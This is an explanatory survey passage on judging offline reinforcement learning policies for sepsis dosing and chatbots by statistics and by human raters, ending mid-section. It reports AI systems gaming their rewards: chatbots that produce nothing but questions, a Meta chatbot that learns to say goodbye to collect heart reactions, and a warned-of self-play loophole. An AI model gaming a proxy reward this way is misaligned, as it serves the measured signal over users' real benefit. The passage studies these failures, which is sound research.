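# Human Judgement as a Test of Learned Decision Policies in Dialogue and Clinical Treatment

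## Why people are asked to judge policies that cannot be tried out

Human evaluation of a learned policy means asking people to judge a computer program's choices, usually because nobody can try the program out freely. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, such as a chatbot's next reply or the next drug dose a hospital program recommends. Both kinds of program can learn their policies from records of what people or earlier programs did. Statistical methods can estimate from the same records how well a new policy would do, but they often fail, and researchers have then asked crowd workers, users and clinicians to judge the policy.

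### Learning from records instead of trial and error

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning about sequences of decisions. At each step the program observes a state, takes an action and may receive a reward, a number the program is trained to maximize. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. The reward might be based on positive sentiment in the user's answers or on a sale.

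The most common clinical example is sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree about the best doses. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses records of 19,275 intensive care patients to set up the problem of choosing doses. The state summarises 47 features of the patient, such as vital signs and laboratory results, in four-hour intervals. Each action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible treatments. The reward is zero until the end of the record, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died.

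A reinforcement learning program normally learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour according to the results of its actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains why this is unsuitable in both examples. A half-trained policy cannot be allowed to treat patients, and a chatbot would need more conversations with live people than most developers can pay for. Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) avoids the trials by learning from a fixed set of past records. The policy that produced those records is called the behaviour policy. In the sepsis case, it is the combined habits of the clinicians who treated the patients.

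To improve on the recorded decisions, a policy must sometimes choose differently, and the records do not show what would have happened if those choices had been made. Small errors also compound, because one unusual action leads to states that the training data hardly covers. Levine and colleagues give a worst-case bound in which the expected number of mistakes by a program that only imitates correct decisions grows with the square of the number of decisions. The growth is only linear if the program can gather new data while following its own policy.

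Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment more highly, though it had almost never been tried on them. A clinician would spot this mistake at once, but it is unclear whether a statistical test would.

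### How off-policy evaluation works

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates, from records made under other policies, how well a new policy would do. Many of its methods rest on importance sampling. If the records cover $N$ patients and patient $n$ ended with total reward $R_n$, the estimated value of the new policy is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

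The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment $a_t$ that the patient received in state $s_t$, and the denominator is the probability that the clinicians would choose it. A patient's weight is the product of these ratios over all the decisions in their stay. Patients whose treatment resembles the new policy's recommendations get more weight, and the weight is zero for patients who received any treatment the policy would never have chosen for them.

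Suppose 100 patients are in the same state, each receives one decision, and the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. Clinicians gave 20 patients a high dose, of whom 15 survived, and 80 a low dose, of whom 56 survived. The new policy always recommends the high dose, so each high-dose patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each low-dose patient a weight of 0. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is 15 × 5 / 100 = 0.75, compared with an actual rate of 0.71 under the clinicians' decisions. This estimate uses the 20 high-dose patients to represent all 100, which is reasonable if clinicians chose the dose for no reason connected with survival.

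Now suppose the same choice comes up three times in each stay. Only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of patients, or 0.8%, will have had the high dose every time, and each of them has a weight of 125. If the records happen to include one such patient, who survived, the estimate is 125/100 = 1.25, a survival rate of 125%. If that patient died, the estimate is zero. A common fix, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. This keeps the estimate within the possible range, at 1 or 0, but it still depends on one person. The plain estimator is unbiased but can vary wildly, and weighted importance sampling reduces that variation but introduces some bias.

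Real stays involve more than three decisions, with an average of 13 in the data of Gottesman and colleagues. Of the 3,855 patients in their test set, only 25 on average had any weight under the learned policy, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 intervals. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action in each state kept only 167 patients. The AI Clinician, published in 2018, is a policy that recommends sepsis doses. Its developers, replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), accepted that one can infer little where the policy and the clinicians differ, whichever of them was right. Researchers still published such estimates despite extreme weights. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reported that a successor to the AI Clinician beat the clinicians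 on three estimators, with each patient's importance ratio capped at ten billion.

Other estimators rely on a model. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a model to predict the eventual reward of each action if the new policy makes all later decisions, then averages the predictions over the patients' starting states. It uses far more of the data, but the model has to extrapolate for rare treatments. The doubly robust estimator starts from such predictions and corrects them with importance-weighted errors from the records. In theory it is unbiased if either the behaviour policy is known or the model is right, but in clinical work researchers have to estimate both.

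Models do help with some tasks, such as ranking policies. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, cites earlier work in which FQE put policies in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Ranking policies by the values predicted during their own training gave a correlation below 0.3. The stroke study itself, using 44,894 patient trajectories, found that predictions of this second kind were 5 to 131 times too high.

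### Why never treating patients can score well

The estimate is biased as well as noisy, because the patients who keep their weight in it are not a random sample. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a policy that withholds all treatment from critically ill patients. Clinicians almost never do this, so the weights of critically ill patients who received treatment shrink towards zero. Those patients account for most of the deaths, and therefore most of the negative reward, so a disastrous policy appears excellent once they drop out of the sum.

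Suppose 60 of 100 patients are mildly ill and receive no drugs, and 57 of them survive. The other 40 are critically ill and all receive drugs, and 24 of them survive. The actual survival rate is 81%. For a policy of never treating anyone, weighted importance sampling discards the 40 treated patients and gives an estimated survival rate of 57/60, or 95%.

In one comparison by Gottesman and colleagues using real patient records, a policy of never treating appeared to outperform the clinicians, the learned policy and every other candidate. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), which has clinicians check the patient records behind an estimate of a policy's performance, notes that a "zero-drug" policy had scored well under the same methods that researchers use to justify learned sepsis policies. Nanayakkara and colleagues left statistical off-policy evaluation out of their study. They argued from medical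 expertise and known physiology that their policy was reasonable, and did not claim that it would save more patients than clinicians do.

A simulator built from records has the same problem, because somebody has to decide what happens after a treatment that clinicians rarely gave. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) examined ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulator of this kind, in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* The records contain enough cases to estimate the consequences of 2,238 of the simulator's 17,825 combinations of patient state and treatment. By default, the simulator assigns the other 15,587 the average result of the well-recorded treatments in the same state. An alternative setting assigns them death. Under the default, a policy that picks doses at random achieves 78.0% survival, almost the same as the clinicians' 78.2%. Under the alternative, survival falls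 to 0.8% for random dosing and 41.6% for the clinicians. Neither setting is correct, and the gap between their results is a fair measure of how much the records leave unknown.

### Two estimators, two verdicts

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case in which the choice of estimator reverses the result. The researchers compared several sepsis policies on 500 patients kept out of training. Their own system, R-LLMC, uses a language model to propose doses that clinicians might give and a separate model to choose among them. One comparison policy follows the AI Clinician's approach. True values on their scale must lie between −1, if every patient dies, and +1.

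| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q estimate | Effective sample size, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | +0.667 | +0.567 | 500 |
| AI-Clinician-style policy | −0.517 | +0.646 | 1.0 |
| R-LLMC | +0.881 | +0.685 | 1.9 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | +0.395 | 1.0 |

The AI-Clinician-style policy scores better than the clinicians under fitted Q evaluation but far worse under doubly robust estimation. The 95% interval around the doubly robust estimate runs from −0.695 to +1.105, which covers most of the possible range and extends above its maximum. The estimate for random doses is itself impossible, because it is below −1, the lowest score a policy can get.

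The effective sample sizes in the last column explain much of this. Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients who would provide as much information as the unequally weighted ones do. For the AI-Clinician-style policy it is 1.0, because a single patient holds almost all the weight. For the clinicians it is 500 by definition, because comparing a policy with itself gives every patient the same weight.

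R-LLMC scores higher than the clinicians on both estimators, and Pei and colleagues treat such agreement as more informative than either number alone. The support is still weak, because the effective sample size is only 1.9 and the doubly robust estimate uses the same fitted predictions as the fitted Q estimate, so the two can share an error. Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that agreement between estimators is a useful diagnostic, but that their shared assumptions still need to be examined. Even a model that Pei and colleagues trained simply to imitate the clinicians had an effective sample size of only 2.46.

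A policy that cannot be tried out can still be compared with what clinicians did. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) reports that a new sepsis policy matched the recorded action 64% of the time overall and 86% of the time in the last few steps of a stay. A match rate can reveal that a policy behaves oddly, but not that it is better than the clinicians, because a perfect copy of them would score 100%.

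Another approach is to check whether patients did better when their treatment was closer to the policy's recommendation. However, sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and that alone can make a policy look good on this test. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended, and found that mortality was lowest where the difference was zero, but they got much the same curve when they replaced the learned policy's recommendations with random doses or no treatment. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a regression version of this test because OPE estimates a policy's value under one fixed reward, so it gives no direct way to compare policies trained on different rewards.

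Dialogue policies are also hard to judge from logs. A sepsis program chooses among 25 treatments, but a chatbot can produce practically any sentence, so a log will seldom contain the reply that a new policy would have given, let alone the user's answer to it. Automatic scores that compare a reply with a reference text are a poor substitute. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that many of these scores correlate only very weakly with human judgement.

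### Four forms of human judgement

Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to turn to expert clinicians and the clinical literature when statistical evaluation is unreliable. People have knowledge that is missing from the records, such as how a drug works or what makes a reply rude. But neither a clinician reviewing a recommended dose nor a statistician has seen what it would have done to the patient. The value of a person's judgement therefore depends on exactly what they did to reach it, and published studies use four main ways of collecting such judgements.

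In a live conversation, the rater talks with the chatbot and then scores it. Smith and colleagues, for instance, had crowd workers exchange six messages each way with a chatbot and then rate it from 1 to 5. The rater experiences the policy's actions as a user would, including how one reply affects the next.

In a **transcript rating**, the rater reads all or part of someone else's conversation. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) describes this as less time-consuming and laborious but probably less reliable. Often the rater sees only one reply to a fixed piece of dialogue, which hides faults such as repetition that emerge over several turns. But researchers can show the same transcripts to many raters and reuse them when a new system appears.

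In an **independent choice**, a clinician reads a patient's record without seeing the policy's recommendation and states what treatment they would give. The researchers then measure how far the policy's recommendation is from the clinician's choice. This keeps the recommendation from influencing the clinician, but it treats the clinician's choice as the standard, so a policy that had found a better treatment would score lower for recommending it.

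In a **judgement of a recommendation**, the clinician sees the policy's proposal and either rates it or decides what to do with it. These are different tasks, since a doctor may call a recommendation sensible and still not follow it. Zhao points out that clinicians who accept, modify or ignore advice form a joint policy with the program. A study of their decisions therefore tests the clinicians and program together, and its result may depend on how the screen presents the advice.

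### Scales, comparisons and agreement

Raters usually use a Likert scale or make pairwise comparisons. A Likert scale is a numbered range, for example 1 to 7, for scoring a quality such as fluency. In a pairwise comparison, raters choose the better of two replies, conversations or systems. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that comparison is easier, because a person who gives absolute scores has to apply the same standard from the first item to the last. However, a comparison only ranks the options, so the better of two chatbots may still be bad. Likert scales remain more common, according to *CADS* (2024), a review of research on summarising dialogues.

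Either way, researchers need to know whether different raters give the same answers. The raw percentage of agreement misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two doctors each classify the same 100 recommended doses as safe or unsafe:

| | Doctor B: safe | Doctor B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: safe | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Doctor A: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

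They agree on 85 doses. But Doctor A says "safe" 90% of the time and Doctor B 85% of the time, so two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78 of the doses. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.78}{1 - 0.78} \approx 0.32$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If both doctors had called half the doses unsafe, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. In this example, the doctors agree on only 5 of the 20 doses that at least one of them considered unsafe, which matters a good deal if the purpose is to catch dangerous advice.

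Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, Fleiss' kappa extends this to larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing answers and numerical scales. Values vary in dialogue research. In *CausalScore* (2024), 16 annotators made 1,800 pairwise judgements of replies, with an alpha of 0.67, which the paper describes as moderate. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, experts compared pairs of dialogues and reached a kappa of 0.83. Many studies report no figure, which *CADS* criticises.

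High agreement shows that raters apply a similar standard, but it doesn't show that their judgements are valid, meaning that they measure what researchers take them to measure. Ten doctors with the same training may agree about a dose and all be wrong about its effect on the patient.

### Judging a policy and training one

Developers can also use people's opinions earlier, to train the policy. For example, they might collect thousands of pairwise choices between chatbot replies, fit a model that predicts which reply people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. In an evaluation, the policy is already fixed, and people's opinions are used only to assess it.

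People can be asked "which reply is better?" both to train a policy and to test it, but their answers mean different things in each case. If a chatbot has learned to please a certain kind of rater, a high score from more raters of that kind shows that the training worked. It is much weaker evidence that the replies are true or useful. As Zhao observes, learning the reward from people also does not settle what the policy should aim at; somebody still has to choose whose preferences count.

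Sepsis policies mostly learn from recorded survival, so clinicians who rate them later are not judging policies trained on clinicians' ratings. But these clinicians are not wholly independent, because the habits of their profession shaped both the records from which the policy learned and their own opinion of what dose is sensible.

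## Offline-trained chatbots rated by Mechanical Turk workers, 2019 and 2020

A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used human ratings to test chatbots in two studies, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) and *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020). The group trained the bots by offline reinforcement learning (RL) on logged conversations with people, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to chat with the bots and score them. In both studies, the workers scored the group's new method above older forms of offline RL but below a language model trained without RL.

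### Turning users' reactions into rewards

For the 2020 study, the group trained more than 40 chatbots on film dialogue and on posts from a casual conversation forum on Reddit. It put them on a website where people could talk to them and collected 46,061 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. People often use abusive language with chatbots, so the researchers removed profanities, along with one-character messages and invalid inputs, which left 45,179 pairs. Many bots had written the replies, so the behaviour policy was a mixture quite unlike the policy the researchers were training.

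The website had buttons for voting a reply up or down, but users pressed them too rarely to provide a good training signal. The researchers therefore looked for signs of approval in the text itself. They computed 30 candidate measures for each reply and kept the eight that best matched the available votes. Conversation length, which earlier researchers had treated as a sign of engagement, was no greater for upvoted replies, so they excluded it.

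Only two of the eight rewards come directly from the user's next message. They are its sentiment, which the group estimated with a program trained to predict the emojis in tweets, and laughter, a count of strings such as "ha" and "lol". Together they carry 20% of the weight in the combined reward. Another 30% goes to two measures of how closely the bot's reply resembles what the user had just written. The remaining 50% rewards the bot for expressing positive sentiment, asking questions, and not repeating itself within a reply or across the conversation. These measures are crude; for example, a reply earns half a point for containing a question word and another half for a question mark, whether or not the question makes sense.

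### KL-control

The bots write their replies one word at a time from a vocabulary of 20,000. The group built on Q-learning, the standard method, which estimates the total future reward of each possible next word and picks the word with the highest estimate. The logs contain few examples of most words in most contexts, so many of the estimates are little better than guesses, and picking the highest favours words whose reward is most overestimated. The sepsis policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients had failed in much the same way.

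Plain Q-learning, which the researchers call Batch Q, exploited the reward for questions by producing almost nothing else. Its sentences were as long as the program allowed and included odd phrases such as "where did you say to me?"

KL-control adds a penalty for straying from a language model trained beforehand on ordinary text. The group's objective is to maximize

$$L(q) = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(\tau)}[r(\tau)] - D_{KL}[q(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau)], \qquad D_{KL}[q\,\|\,p] = \sum_{\tau} q(\tau)\log\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}$$

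Here $\tau$ is a sequence of words, $r(\tau)$ is its reward, and $q(\tau)$ and $p(\tau)$ are its probabilities under the new policy and the pre-trained language model. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy produces more sequences that are unlikely under the language model. A smaller constant $c$ gives the reward more influence relative to this term.

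Suppose the language model gives a dull reply 90% of the time and a cheerful one 10% of the time, and the rewards are 0 and 2. A policy that only maximized reward would always choose the cheerful reply. The best policy under KL-control multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/c}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $c = 2$, the value in the 2020 study, it chooses the cheerful reply about 23% of the time. A garbled reply with an original probability of one in a million would need a reward of nearly 28 to reach even odds against ordinary replies with a reward of zero.

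For a single word $a$ in conversation state $s$, the objective amounts to adding $\log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$ to the scaled reward, where $\pi$ is the new policy. The first term favours plausible words. The second discourages the policy from putting all its probability on a few words, a common failure that makes a chatbot repeat the same bland phrases.

The group tested two versions of KL-control. KL-control Q keeps the usual maximum over estimated rewards, while KL-control Ψ replaces it with a smoother function that is less sensitive to one inflated estimate. They also made the estimates more pessimistic by running the network five times, each time with a different random part switched off, and keeping the lowest estimate. For comparison, they adapted an existing offline method, discrete Batch Constrained Q-learning (DBCQ), which draws candidate words from the language model and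 picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

KL penalties later became a core technique for fine-tuning pre-trained language models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), though some recent large-scale training omits them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that such a penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward but does not fix the reward. So the penalty could keep the MIT bots' sentences plausible even if the eight measures were a poor guide to good conversation.

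### How the workers rated the bots

In the 2019 study, 90 workers gave 718 ratings, each after a conversation of at least three turns. In the 2020 study, 80 workers gave 600 ratings, 40 for each model, after conversations of at least six turns. Both studies used 7-point Likert scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. Diversity is how varied the bot's replies are, and relatedness is how well they fit what the user has written. The researchers also added the five scores to give a total between 5 and 35.

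The workers could type whatever they liked, which Jaques and colleagues consider a more meaningful test than the usual practice of evaluating a policy in the same limited game environment where it learned. Because of this freedom, no two workers rated the same conversation. A low score may be due to a bad bot, a strict rater or an unlucky exchange, and the ratings alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

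Before the workers rated the RL bots, the researchers saved each one at three stages of training, chatted informally with the three versions and kept the best. They chose the reward weights the same way, from three sets. The workers, who were new to the bots, therefore rated versions that the researchers had already liked.

### The untrained language model came first

The table gives the average scores from the 2020 study. The baseline, VHRED, is a language model trained on ordinary text but not on rewards. The votes come from the up and down buttons, and the last column measures users' reactions, such as sentiment and laughter. Both are in standard deviations above or below average.

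| Model | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total | Votes | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline language model | 2.65 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 2.43 | 3.08 | 16.03 | +0.27 | −0.04 |
| KL-control Q | 2.23 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 12.18 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| KL-control Ψ | 1.98 | 2.73 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 2.40 | 11.30 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| DBCQ | 1.80 | 1.49 | 3.22 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 10.17 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
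| Batch Q, pessimistic | 1.53 | 2.15 | 1.60 | 1.53 | 2.58 | 9.38 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Batch Q | 1.30 | 2.85 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 2.18 | 8.70 | −0.16 | +0.01 |

KL-control did better than the other offline methods. KL-control Q had the best total of these, 12.18 (95% confidence interval 10.59 to 13.77), against 8.70 for plain Q-learning, and a test comparing the two KL-control bots with the competing RL bots found a significant difference (p < .005). But the baseline scored 16.03 (14.10 to 17.96), and its interval doesn't overlap with that of KL-control Q. On the quality question alone, the baseline leads by only 0.42 points and the intervals overlap, so the evidence that RL made the bots worse is stronger for the total than for quality. None of the bots was good, since a bot that scored 4, the middle of the scale, on every question would have a total of 20.

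The earlier ratings follow the same pattern. Their baseline was an improved version of VHRED from Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues' *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019), with extra training to keep track of sentiment and meaning. The 2019 RL study leaves this model out of its main table of ratings, but acknowledges in a footnote that RL did not improve on its rated quality. A table in the appendix to the 2020 paper gives the baseline a score of 18.59, compared with 14.67 for the best KL-control bot. The same table lists a total of 11.91 for plain Q-learning, although its five scores add up to 10.92. Both KL-control bots score higher than either figure.

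In their abstract, Jaques and colleagues claim "significant improvements over existing deep offline RL approaches", and the ratings support this. They also call the method "viable for improving any existing generative dialog model", which is harder to defend, since people preferred the model without it. They are more candid in the discussion, where they concede that the rewards were insufficient to raise human quality ratings, at least with the limited data available, and leave open what a chatbot should optimize.

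KL-control may still suit a developer who needs a chatbot to be polite and positive even if some users find it less interesting. A bot trained with KL-control to express positive sentiment expressed more of it in the workers' chats than either the baseline or the version of VHRED with extra sentiment training. However, this success is a measured change in the bot's language, and the workers' ratings count against the bot as a conversation partner.

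### Repetition as an explanation

The researchers attribute the low scores to repetition. The RL bots repeated words more than the baseline did, both within a reply and over a conversation, even though 30% of their reward was for avoiding this. They suggest that, with so little data, the bots settled on a narrow range of remarks that had earned high rewards in the logs.

The ratings partly support this. The gap between the baseline and KL-control Q is largest for diversity, at 1.40 of the 3.85 points in total, but fluency and empathy contribute another 0.95 and 0.80. Repetition may have lowered those scores too, since a bot that repeats itself can seem clumsy and inattentive, but this can't be checked from the study.

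A bot can also score high on diversity and still converse badly. DBCQ came closest to the baseline on diversity, at 3.22, but had the worst fluency of any bot, at 1.49. Jaques and colleagues describe its varied output as random. A rater who answers the diversity question accurately will give random output a high score, so the diversity score can only be interpreted alongside the others.

### Happier users, lower ratings

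The two KL-control bots drew more positive reactions from users than the baseline did, but received lower ratings. KL-control Ψ had the best reaction score in the table, +0.25, but its total rating was almost five points below the baseline's. The baseline also scored highest on the votes users cast with the buttons. RL improved on the baseline only in the signals that the researchers inferred from what users wrote, and not in the ratings or votes, which users gave deliberately.

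Politeness probably explains some of this. In an example from the 2020 paper, the KL-control bot answers a casual greeting by wishing the user a great day, and the user thanks it and calls it very sweet. The exchange scores well on sentiment, but the user learns only that the bot is friendly. People return pleasantries by habit, so a bot can get positive replies with a few cheerful phrases.

The 2019 results show a weaker version of the split between ratings and reactions. Users again reacted slightly better to the KL-control bots than to the baseline, but the reaction scores for all six models lay between −0.05 and +0.03, and the pessimistic form of plain Q-learning scored as well as the best KL-control bot. The evidence that ratings fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that users enjoyed the conversations more.

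### Which reward worked best

The group also trained eight bots, each on a single reward, using KL-control Ψ with pessimistic estimates. Which reward was best depends on the column.

| Reward | Quality | Total | Votes | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less repetition by the bot | 2.48 | 15.48 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Word overlap with the user's message | 2.58 | 14.60 | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| Votes | 2.53 | 14.53 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
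| Positive sentiment from the user | 2.60 | 14.40 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Laughter from the user | 2.53 | 14.28 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Questions from the bot | 2.43 | 14.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Similar meaning to the user's message | 2.05 | 12.85 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Positive sentiment from the bot | 1.90 | 12.05 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

Training on users' positive sentiment gave the highest score on the quality question, 2.60, which Jaques and colleagues take as evidence for the value of implicit signals. Word overlap scored 2.58 and votes 2.53, so the lead is much smaller than the confidence intervals of about half a point either way. Training to reduce repetition gave the highest total, 15.48. The paper describes this bot too as having the best quality "over all", which readers could mistake for a reference to the quality score. In the earlier ratings, training on users' sentiment came first on both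 measures, with 2.47 for quality and 15.40 in total.

The success of the repetition reward fits the group's explanation for the low scores, but workers gave the bot trained with it only 2.95 for diversity, slightly less than the bot trained to elicit laughter. Its high total came mostly from fluency and empathy, where it scored highest of the eight bots.

All eight bots score lower than the baseline in the previous table, both on quality and in total, although the best come close. The comparison is uncertain because different workers may have rated the two sets. The 80 workers each rated seven or eight bots and gave 600 ratings in total, so 40 workers rated seven bots and 40 rated eight. The workers who rated eight bots probably rated the eight in this table.

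Across the eight bots, the total rating has a correlation of about 0.7 with votes and −0.2 with users' reactions. Eight bots are too few for a firm conclusion, but it is suggestive that the bot trained to sound positive drew the warmest reactions and had the lowest total rating. Training on votes did not bring in more votes. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of examples, though they had still used the same votes to choose their eight rewards from the original 30.

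### The self-play study

The group had reason to expect its rewards to work better. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, including Jaques, had found that similar measures tracked human ratings closely. They compared 12 chatbots, which differed in the type of language model (three types), the training text (two sets), and whether they had the extra training in sentiment and meaning. Workers and people from the researchers' own institution chatted with the bots and gave 565 ratings, 36 to 56 per bot.

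The team preferred live chat because a bot can do well on a fixed transcript and still be a terrible conversation partner. In one example, a bot sensibly answers "you're weird" with "i'm sorry". In a live conversation, the same bot apologizes repeatedly and tells a sad user that it doesn't want to know.

The team also asked groups of six to eight workers to compare pairs of replies to fixed pieces of dialogue. The workers agreed very little, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.176 for the bots trained on film dialogue and 0.120 for those trained on Reddit. Between 27% and 39% of the quality judgements were ties. The live ratings, by contrast, showed a significant benefit from the extra training (p = .003). This is reasonable evidence that the fixed comparisons were noisy. It doesn't show that live raters agree more, because each live conversation had only one rater. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019),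 the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, called the team's account of fixed evaluation somewhat unfair because earlier researchers had often shown raters several turns of dialogue.

Live ratings are expensive, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues built an automatic substitute. They had each bot hold 100 ten-turn conversations with itself, then scored the conversations with a weighted sum of measures such as sentiment, laughter, similarity of meaning and the use of questions. They set the weights by linear regression on the human quality ratings, each time leaving out the bot whose score they wanted to predict. The predicted scores correlated above 0.7 with human ratings of quality and above 0.8 with those of empathy. Earlier automatic measures had correlations below 0.5.

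The correlation is between the average scores of 12 bots, so a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The method may reduce the number of people needed to test a new bot, but it still needs human ratings of earlier bots to set the weights.

Reviewers worried more about developers training a bot to score well on the formula. One NeurIPS reviewer noted that a bot that controls both sides of a conversation could ask itself only the questions it answers well, or recite human conversations from its training data. The reviewer thought RL might find such tricks even if nobody intended to cheat. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave a similar warning, and advised pairing the bot with a fixed partner when training on the score. The NeurIPS meta-review, which explains the decision to accept the paper, described the problem as theoretical for the time being because none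 of the 12 bots had trained on the score. It described self-play as a cheap way to catch faults such as excessive repetition, though the results might be too optimistic.

The offline RL studies then used several of the same measures as rewards, and the resulting bots repeated themselves and scored below the baseline. The studies did not use self-play or the exact formula, so these results do not refute the correlation, but they do illustrate the limits of a correlation. Positive reactions may be a fair sign of good conversation among bots not trained to elicit them, because those bots have few other ways to get them. Training a bot to elicit positive reactions gives it ways to get them without conversing well.

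### The same trade-off at a larger scale

Meta later tried rewards from users' reactions with far more data and a much stronger model. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users can attach to a message from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, but at Meta's scale that supplied 100,000 examples. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not trained on those predictions, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live use.

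They then trained two chatbots partly on the predicted reactions and compared them with a third trained without them, in a live test with at least a million prompts for each. Love reactions rose by 9.7% when the predicted reactions had a small weight in training and by 28% when they had a larger one. Helpfulness scores, from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences, fell by 4% and 16% respectively. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the two chatbots learned to say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and the chatbot with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn.

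The MIT group's difficulty with sparse votes therefore looks like a problem of scale, since Meta could train on a signal that very few users sent. Even with more data, a pleasant reaction did not reliably indicate a helpful conversation. Meta's evidence for this is weaker in one respect, because a model scored helpfulness and users did not rate quality.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train language models on the content of users' follow-up messages, rather than on sentiment scores or reactions, using 14,000 logged conversations. If a user asks for a yes or no and then complains that the answer was too long, the model recalculates the probability of each word in its answer after seeing the complaint. Training then makes the words that became less likely rarer in future answers. One model with 8 billion parameters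 improved on every benchmark tested, rising from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. A smaller model gained more on that test but got worse on difficult maths and coding prompts. The paper reports results from automatic benchmarks and simulated users, but no test in which new people chatted with the trained models. Such a test had shown the MIT group that its bots were worse than the model they started from.

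## How the way of asking raters changes the verdict on a dialogue policy

The workers in the MIT studies chatted with each bot and then scored the whole conversation. Other researchers have asked people to read conversations between two programs, decide how much to give a chatbot asking for donations, or choose between two replies. The method can change the result. When Smith and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two bots sounded more human, the same bot won 93% of the time under one method and 54% under another.

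### Reading conversations between two programs

Gupta, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management*, built a chatbot in which ten small language models, called experts, each propose five replies on every turn. Most of the experts specialize in one kind of remark, such as asking questions or sounding cheerful. A policy called the dialogue manager, trained by offline RL, then picks one of the 50 replies. It has far fewer options to choose from than the MIT bots, which built each reply word by word. The reward is again the positive sentiment of the user's next message.

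The people who judged the manager never spoke to it. DialoGPT, another language model, played the user, and the researchers saved 100 conversations for each version of the policy. They recruited 80 workers to read the conversations and collected 600 ratings. The fluency score is

$$\text{fluency} = 1 - \frac{G(N)}{N}$$

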